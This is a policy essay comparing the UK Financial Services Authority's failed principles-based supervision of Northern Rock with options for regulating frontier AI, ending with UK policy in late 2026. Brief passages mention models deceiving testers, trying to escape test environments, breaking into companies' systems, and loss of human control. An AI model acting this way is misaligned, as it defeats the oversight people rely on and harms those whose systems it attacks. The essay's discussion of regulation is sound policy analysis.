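The FSA's board said that better supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome at Northern Rock. *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, a press release reproduced by Mondo Visione, also confirmed the board's support for a more principles-based approach. The board had an interest in both conclusions. It may be right about 2007, because Northern Rock had already built its business around market funding by the time banking specialists took over its supervision that February. A supervisor who challenged the bank's managers in 2005 would have had a much better chance of changing the outcome.

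### The verdict on the FSA

A year later, after the government had nationalised Northern Rock and rescued Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), the FSA's leaders sounded very different. On 12 March 2009 Sants said in a speech that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". People still quote the remark, but it is only part of the explanation, because an honest banker who was badly wrong about risk could also have ruined a bank, and the FSA's own auditors had mostly found that supervisors were not paying attention.

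Elsewhere in the speech, Sants called it "illusory" to think the FSA could operate on principles alone, and said that rules were necessary in areas such as firms' financial soundness, according to Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009), a law firm's summary. He promised a more intrusive style in which supervisors would assess managers' judgements. He also insisted that the FSA had changed its old approach without abandoning it.

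Turner published his own assessment, the Turner Review, six days later. He thought the FSA's style of supervision came from a belief, shared by bankers, many academic economists and regulators in several countries, that markets correct themselves and firms are the best judges of their own risks. If that were true, checking a bank's procedures would be enough. He recommended that banks hold more and better capital, and that regulators pay much more attention to whether banks could keep funding themselves.

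The FSA then changed how it supervised large firms. It planned to hire 280 more specialists and supervisors by the end of 2009, a 30% increase, according to MPA's *FSA gets tough*. Before the crisis, its checks on applicants for senior bank jobs mainly looked for criminal convictions, including irrelevant ones such as driving offences. Between October 2008 and January 2010, it interviewed 332 candidates and rejected 25. In 2010, it adopted a policy of fining firms up to 20% of their revenue from the business involved, and individuals up to 40% of their pay.

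In July 2009 the same committee of MPs still concluded that the FSA had "failed dreadfully" in supervising banks and had lacked the confidence to make unpopular decisions, according to *'FSA failed dreadfully' says Treasury Committee*. The Conservative Party promised to abolish the FSA. Sants replied that the structure of regulation had not been a major cause of the crisis, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2010). In April 2013 two new regulators replaced the FSA. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) deals mainly with how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

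### Were the principles to blame?

Broad principles don't explain why banks had too little capital in 2008, because detailed rules already governed it. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before anyone else's. The international Basel accords required banks to hold capital worth 8% of their assets, after weighting each asset for its risk. Under the first accord, mortgages normally had a weight of 50%, so a bank needed £4 of capital for every £100 it had lent. The second accord allowed banks to calculate their own weights if the regulator approved their models. If a bank's model produced a weight of 15%, the bank needed only £1.20 for every £100, and a loss of 1.2% on its mortgages would wipe that out.

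The FSA approved Northern Rock's models at the end of June 2007. This made the bank appear to have more capital than it needed, and in July it announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. When the run began, the authorities said in a joint statement that the FSA judged Northern Rock to be solvent and above its capital requirement. The bank had met the detailed capital rule, but it was running out of cash, and the rules on liquidity were weak.

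RBS also had a combination of weak rules and weak supervision. According to MPA's *Treasury Committee forces FSA report into RBS failure*, the FSA's report on the bank concluded that inadequate international rules had permitted its weak capital position, and that the FSA had done little fundamental analysis of the bank's assets. The FSA later acknowledged major failures in both the international capital rules and its own supervision.

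The Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* concluded that the Basel rules had not worked and had arguably made things worse by distracting the leading experts. The MPs on the committee wanted to add a leverage ratio, a minimum amount of capital that ignores risk weights. If the ratio were 3%, the bank in the example above would need at least £3 for every £100 of mortgages, whatever its model showed. This proposal fits neither side of the usual argument, because it is a rule, but one simple enough to leave much less room for a bank and its regulator to make the same mistake.

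Black has another reason to doubt that the principles were at fault. The FSA was running a tough programme called Treating Customers Fairly while it was neglecting Northern Rock. Based on a single principle, the programme required firms to show that they achieved six outcomes for ordinary customers at every stage, from designing a product to dealing with people after the sale. Firms had to send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff. When firms offered surveys of satisfied customers as evidence, the FSA objected that people can be happy with a product that is wrong for them. Black thinks the FSA could be this intrusive because banks were not threatening to move their British high street business to New York. She argues that the FSA's problem may have been that it was "not principles based enough", since it never supervised the soundness of banks in this way.

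This kind of argument can excuse almost any policy, because its supporters can always say that nobody applied it properly. Retail customers also fared poorly. Banks continued to mis-sell payment protection insurance, which was meant to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost their job, and eventually paid about £38 billion in compensation. Still, the FSA enforced the same principles in two very different ways, so their wording alone cannot explain what happened at Northern Rock.

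The principles made weak supervision more dangerous. A simple limit on short-term market funding might have restrained Northern Rock even if nobody from the FSA had visited it, whereas a duty to have "adequate" resources had little effect until a supervisor examined the bank. Black notes that the crisis tested many approaches to regulation around the world and that all of them failed at least once.

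British regulators have since returned to broad standards in consumer protection. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which began to apply in July 2023, requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm and monitor what happens to their customers, and their boards must review the results at least once a year. The FCA published long guidance alongside the duty. The duty resembles Treating Customers Fairly much more than the FSA's supervision of Northern Rock, and it does not replace the detailed rules on bank capital.

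### What carries over to frontier AI

Banks had the right procedures and still made reckless decisions, and an AI developer with a safety framework, a risk committee and a full set of test reports could do the same. Supervisors would need to question the developer's plans as well as its paperwork, for example by asking why it wants to train a more capable model before it has fixed a known security problem. Northern Rock shows how easily the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues want alongside broad principles can disappear. After the audit, the FSA set a minimum number of supervisors for each high-impact firm. A law on frontier AI could set a minimum from the start, so that a busy regulator could not quietly move supervisors elsewhere.

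Supervisors also need the right skills. Asking insurance specialists to oversee a bank is much like asking data protection lawyers to assess whether a model could help someone make a virus. The FSA recruited its extra staff after the banks had failed, but an AI regulator would need skilled staff before it began relying on broad duties.

Penalties have to matter to the company and the people who run it. In May 2008 the FSA fined the chief executive of a listed company for the first time. The fine was £14,000, and he ran the furniture retailer Land of Leather, which had let untrained staff sell insurance. In 2012 MPs were surprised that nobody had been held meaningfully accountable for the failure of RBS, according to Cover's *Treasury Committee condemns FSA*. An AI regulator could link fines to revenue and interview candidates for the most important safety jobs, as the FSA eventually did for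 senior jobs at banks.

A regulator and a firm can still share a blind spot. Extra inspectors who believed what the bankers believed would have approved the same decisions. AI developers and government testers often rely on similar tests and recruit from the same small group of experts, so both could miss the same danger. A leverage ratio helps because it does not depend on anyone's estimate of risk. The closest equivalent for AI might be to limit the number of users of every new frontier model for its first few weeks, however well it did in testing. This would delay the full release of some harmless models, just as a leverage ratio makes some safe banks hold more capital than they need.

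Political pressure is also a risk for AI regulators. The FSA was formally independent but still absorbed the message that driving business away from London would be its worst mistake. Governments that want AI companies to invest in their countries can send a regulator the same message without changing any law.

### What does not carry over

The FSA regulated tens of thousands of firms, and it gave Northern Rock less attention than it gave bigger banks. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a regulator could give each one the kind of supervision that the FSA intended for its most important firms but did not give to all of them.

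AI supervisors would also have a harder task than bank supervisors did. The FSA could have compared Northern Rock's funding with that of other banks, and the remedies were familiar, such as relying more on savers' deposits. The science on some of AI's dangers is still missing, so better supervision would achieve less there than it could have in banking.

Trust may also be harder to establish between AI developers and their regulators. Black (2008) argued in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* that principles-based regulation can help to create trust but cannot work unless some already exists. Banks and their regulators had dealt with each other for decades, while AI developers and regulators are only beginning to. The first formal requests for information in Europe came weeks after models had broken into other companies' systems.

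The authorities could also contain Northern Rock's failure after it happened. A government guarantee stopped the run within days, and the state then took over the bank. No government can contain a dangerous model once people have downloaded copies of it, so the most important supervision of frontier AI has to happen before release.

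## Which frontier AI requirements could be fixed now, and which should stay open?

Neither broad duties nor detailed rules prevented the British banking crisis of 2008. Schuett and colleagues argue that policymakers can decide how specific to make each requirement, rather than picking one approach for a whole law. A developer could then face an exact deadline for reporting an accident but only a broad duty to prevent one.

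### How much detail, and who supplies it

Four questions set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be:

- How well do people understand the risk, including the chain of events that leads to harm?
- Is it clear which action would reduce the risk?
- How much does legal certainty matter?
- Do companies already want what the regulator wants?

Hash-matching for known child abuse images does well on all four questions. The harm is familiar, the remedy works, thousands of providers need to know what is required of them, and few would pay for thorough scanning without a firm requirement. A rule on how to stop a model from deceiving its testers would fail the first two questions, even if many people wanted one.

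The legislature, a regulator or a body that sets voluntary standards could write the detail. To choose between them, policymakers should also consider who has the expertise and information, how often the text will need to change, whose interests match the public's, and whether anyone can oversee the body that writes it. An industry-dominated standards body may know the most and still be a poor choice. A regulator that relies on one can keep some control by deciding for itself whether following the standard counts as obeying the law.

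Schuett and colleagues recommend that frontier AI regulation start with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent outsiders would closely monitor how developers met them, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would also urgently build up their own expertise. As good practice emerged, more of the requirements would become rules.

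American nuclear regulation moved in the other direction, from detailed rules to a more principles-based approach starting in the 1990s, because the rules had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island and the industry found them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because the US military had developed nuclear technology and regulators therefore started out knowing more than the companies did, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less.

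### Verdicts on nine safety practices

In 2024 they applied the questions to nine practices that the UK government had listed before its AI Safety Summit the previous year.

| Practice | How specific should a requirement be? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Broad | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which dangerous abilities |
| Testing models, including attacks by red teams | Broad, even in voluntary standards | A developer's own staff know best how to draw out its model's abilities |
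| Reporting to government and the public | Specific | It is fairly clear what to ask for, and companies have reasons to hold it back |
| Security, including protection of model weights | In between | Security experts know a lot, but attacks specific to AI are new |
| Channels for outsiders to report flaws | Specific for ordinary software flaws, broader for AI flaws | Software companies have long run such schemes, but it is often unclear how to fix an AI flaw |
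| Watermarks and other labels for AI content | Fairly specific | Other fields have standards that could be adapted |
| Research on AI risks | Broad, but firmer on access for outside researchers | Little agreement on which research matters most |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Broad | The best techniques keep changing |
| Checks on training data | Broad | Nobody knows the full range of dangers in a dataset |

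Schuett and colleagues call their framework a coarse tool and are unsure exactly where many of the practices belong. The government's list also biased the exercise slightly towards rules, because it excluded a law so broad that it named no practices.

In a survey of 51 experts, 98% agreed that leading AI companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities. But the experts could agree on that without agreeing on which tests to use, so agreement on a practice is not enough for a detailed rule.

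### Six requirements in late 2026

Laws, incidents and company policies have provided much evidence since then. The next table applies the four questions to six requirements that a frontier AI law might contain, and compares each answer with the 2024 verdict on the closest practice.

| Requirement | Risk understood? | Remedy known? | Certainty needed? | Incentives aligned? | Fix now or leave open? | Changed since 2024? |
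|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Partly | Yes | Yes, staff have hours or days to decide | No | Fix | No, but several laws now do it |
| Protection of model weights | Mostly | Mostly | Somewhat | Partly | Fix a minimum | Yes, more specific |
| Dangerous capability tests | Best for cyberattacks | No | Less | Partly | Fix the duty and the list of dangers, leave the tests open | Partly |
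| Outside evaluators' access | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Fix | Yes, firmer |
| Deployment safeguards | Varies by danger | Not reliably | Less | Partly | Leave open | Hardly |
| Threshold for stopping | Poorly | Stopping works, but nobody agrees when to do it | Yes | No | Leave the threshold open, fix the procedure | Partly |

Incident reporting is the easiest of the six to fix now. A regulator can write the requirement itself, because regulators routinely collect information and are less exposed to industry pressure than standards bodies. The EU Code and three American states have since set deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. The list of events to report still needs care, since the break-in at Hugging Face fitted the Code's definitions much better than California's. A new law could also include near misses, where a model tried to escape a test environment and the controls stopped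 it.

Requirements for protecting model weights were close to ready in 2023, when Toner and Fist summarised a series of expert workshops on frontier AI regulation. They thought existing standards for secure software were highly applicable. The EU Code has since added a detailed security list. Other regulators could adopt much of it as a minimum, with help from security agencies that have experience of attacks by foreign states. Prescribing methods for keeping a capable model inside a sandbox would be premature, because the failures of 2026 showed that companies had not worked out how to do it.

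The 2024 verdict on dangerous capability tests still holds. In 2026 METR and OpenAI both found that they could no longer learn enough about the best models from existing tests. But there is now more agreement on which dangers to test for. The EU Code lists four. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists five, and the main addition is AI that automates AI research. Under that proposal the regulator could add dangers to the list but not remove any, since the original ones would be in statute. An incoming government therefore could not drop a politically awkward risk without amending the law.

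A right of access for outside evaluators could be fixed now, before the science is settled, because the evaluators can change their methods at any time. Britain's experience shows why access should be a right. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. That access was voluntary. By 12 October he had announced that the AI Security Institute had resumed testing. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK. It could not overrule the US government, so if the US blocked access again, a developer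 might have to choose between obeying the US and selling in the UK.

Deployment safeguards should mostly stay open. By 2024, research already suggested that altering how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might work better than training it on human ratings. Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards bodies could instead set an objective, such as how well safeguards must resist attempts to get round them. But a refusal rate depends on how hard the testers try. GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate came from OpenAI's own test, and another team's attacks might have produced a very different figure. A regulator could still require a tested plan for withdrawing a model.

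Nobody has found a convincing threshold for stopping development, and the experts disagreed about it in 2024 too. Since then, Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause and OpenAI has released Astra without first updating its framework, which shows that developers should not have the last word. A law can fix who may order a halt, on what evidence and for how long. In ARI's version, named senior officials could order an immediate halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Nobody can test a model properly in 72 hours, so the outcome would depend mostly on how the courts handled extensions.

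A government that is alarmed enough may stop a release even without a written procedure for doing so. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI complains that the administration had no published criteria for these decisions. A written procedure would at least give a developer reasons it could respond to and let it take its case to a judge.

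### Do the seven assumptions hold?

Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on seven assumptions, and they accept that more rules might be better if any of those assumptions were wrong.

**Risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.** This is still true of biological weapons and loss of control, but less true of cyberattacks, where models have found unknown flaws in well-protected software and agents have broken into real companies. A law could therefore be more specific about cyberattacks than about the other two risks.

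**Many safety practices are new.** The evidence supports this for methods specific to AI, such as sandboxes for capable models and AI safety cases, but encryption, access controls and incident reporting are not new.

**Developers are best placed to invent safety practices.** They employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. OpenAI, for example, quickly replaced a cyber test that was no longer useful. But outsiders can find faults that a developer misses, as the AI Security Institute did when it tested Astra.

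**One assumption is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest.** Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge is strong evidence for this, and ARI goes further, claiming that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The pauses of 2026 are evidence against it, though they came after public embarrassment. Even if the assumption is right, it does not settle the argument about rules because, as Schuett and colleagues admit, a company that would interpret a principle selfishly might also look for loopholes in a rule.

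The claim that regulators lack expertise and information is broadly right for Britain. The Equality and Human Rights Commission told MPs and peers in February 2026 that its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35% cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said that regulation could not keep pace with AI. The AI Security Institute has the expertise but no legal power to demand information.

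**Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.** The argument depends most on this assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. Ofcom spotted implausibly low counts of child users by comparing them with its own estimates, while the Financial Services Authority never compared Northern Rock's funding with that of other banks. For loss of control, there may be nothing to compare a developer's claims with, so an assessor could do little more than check that the developer's argument was coherent. Schuett and his co-authors suggest that regulators without their own experts borrow independent ones, which helps only if those experts know how to test the claims.

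**Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.** The largest developers clearly can, since OpenAI and Anthropic stopped important work for weeks in 2026 and carried on. Meta cited legal uncertainty in refusing to sign the EU Code, which suggests that it disliked the uncertainty more than that it couldn't cope. The assumption would be weaker for a start-up that had just trained its first dangerous model.

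### Rules now or rules later?

Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the most developed case for binding standards now. It argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. It also claims that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This fairly describes the three American state laws, but the EU's Article 55 does require developers to reduce systemic risks.

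The group's second argument is that if AI does more and more of the work of AI research, models could improve faster than anyone can revise a standard, while fewer people would be supervising the work. Developers would therefore file confidential reports every three months on how far they had automated their research, and another within four business days of any major change. The reports would have to include measurements such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research and how much of the output a person had checked.

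The third argument for a published minimum is enforcement. ARI says an examiner should ask whether a developer follows its framework and whether that framework meets the government's minimum. The first question is largely technical, and the government could eventually let accredited private firms help answer it, but the second would always stay with the government. With a published minimum, the examiner would not have to start from scratch in each dispute, and a developer could not win one by pointing to its own framework. Passing an examination would never give a developer a safe harbour. The law would apply to developers that had trained a model with 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

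The proposal is weaker on what the minimum would contain. It requires each framework to explain how the developer tests for every listed danger, at what point it must act and when it would tell the government, but a future regulator would have to decide what counts as good enough. The safety level could also never fall from one review to the next, which would stop companies and politicians from weakening standards but could preserve early mistakes. The regulator could relax a technical requirement only if the public stayed equally safe, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

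Toner and Fist argued for waiting. Through workshops, they identified three obstacles to detailed rules: best practice was immature, government agencies lacked the capacity to enforce the rules, and heavy requirements would encourage companies to design models that fell outside the law. They compared the third obstacle to American banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 led people to split large payments into smaller ones. They preferred to start with a register of the most advanced models, so that officials could learn what developers were building before deciding what to require.

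Those arguments date from October 2023. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, and staff from OpenAI and Microsoft had advised the workshops, although the participants also included supporters of regulation. Governments have more capacity now, at least in the AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. The point about immature practice has held up better, and Schuett and colleagues add that a rule naming one method gives developers little reason to invest in a better one. But this argument applies mainly to technical methods, since a deadline for reporting a break-in is unlikely to discourage anyone from inventing a better filter.

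In practice, the two sides differ mainly in how quickly they would set requirements. Toner and Fist wanted developers to report on their own tests first, so that regulators could later require the best of those tests. Under the ARI proposal, too, developers would publish their frameworks before the regulator began its regular reviews of the minimum requirements. A country could reasonably start cautiously on biological weapons and loss of control and move faster on cyberattacks and security.

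### Where UK policy stands

In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Twenty months later there was still no bill or consultation, a delay that Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) criticised. According to Mediafax's Romanian report *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* (2025), the original bill was narrow and would have made companies submit their models to the government's institute for testing. Ministers postponed it to stay in step with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, then talked of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The same report cites a survey in which 88% of Britons thought the government should be able to stop people using an AI product that posed serious risks.

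The most detailed British proposal for a regulator came on 14 September 2026 in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. The committee found that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation and that developers can too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. It wants an AI bill and one independent oversight body, which would monitor harms and risks, set codes of practice and impose sanctions (ITPro, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). High-risk systems might also need approval before release (Legal Cheek, *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights*, 2026).

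Those functions look a lot like Ofcom's, plus a power to block releases, which Ofcom does not have. But the committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. A body designed for those problems would need different staff to deal with catastrophic risks. The regulators who gave evidence in February preferred better co-ordination to a single AI regulator, arguing that specialists in each sector understand how people there use AI. That argument works well for a recruitment tool or a medical device, but less well for a frontier model, which a developer can release to every sector on the same day.

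Nobody appears to have proposed extending the full Online Safety Act design, including its safe harbour, to frontier AI developers. The closest legal provision is a power in the Crime and Policing Act to let Ofcom write a code for AI services. That power concerns illegal content and criminal misuse, and does not cover the theft of a model or a model escaping human control.

Alex Sobel, who chairs the committee, has also introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would prohibit artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) shows how much judgement even a ban would need. The bill defines a superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can subvert or get round human authorities. A regulator would have to decide whether a system had that ability before anyone built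 it, which is why the bill would also restrict its "precursors". The second reading was due on 13 November, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support.

Ministers have preferred smaller steps. In his October speech Narayan said the government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords, to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. She also noted that any reporting duty might fall on the hospitals or power companies that models attacked. If it did, officials might hear about a break-in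 only after the victim had noticed it.

According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the government's formal reply to the committee did not commit it to an AI bill, a statutory regulator or legal powers for the AI Security Institute. Then, on 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that he wants other countries to agree on during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. They include prompt incident reports and independent checks on developers, and Parliament could already require both by law. For now, Burnham has asked the companies to be open and offered them the AI Security Institute's help.
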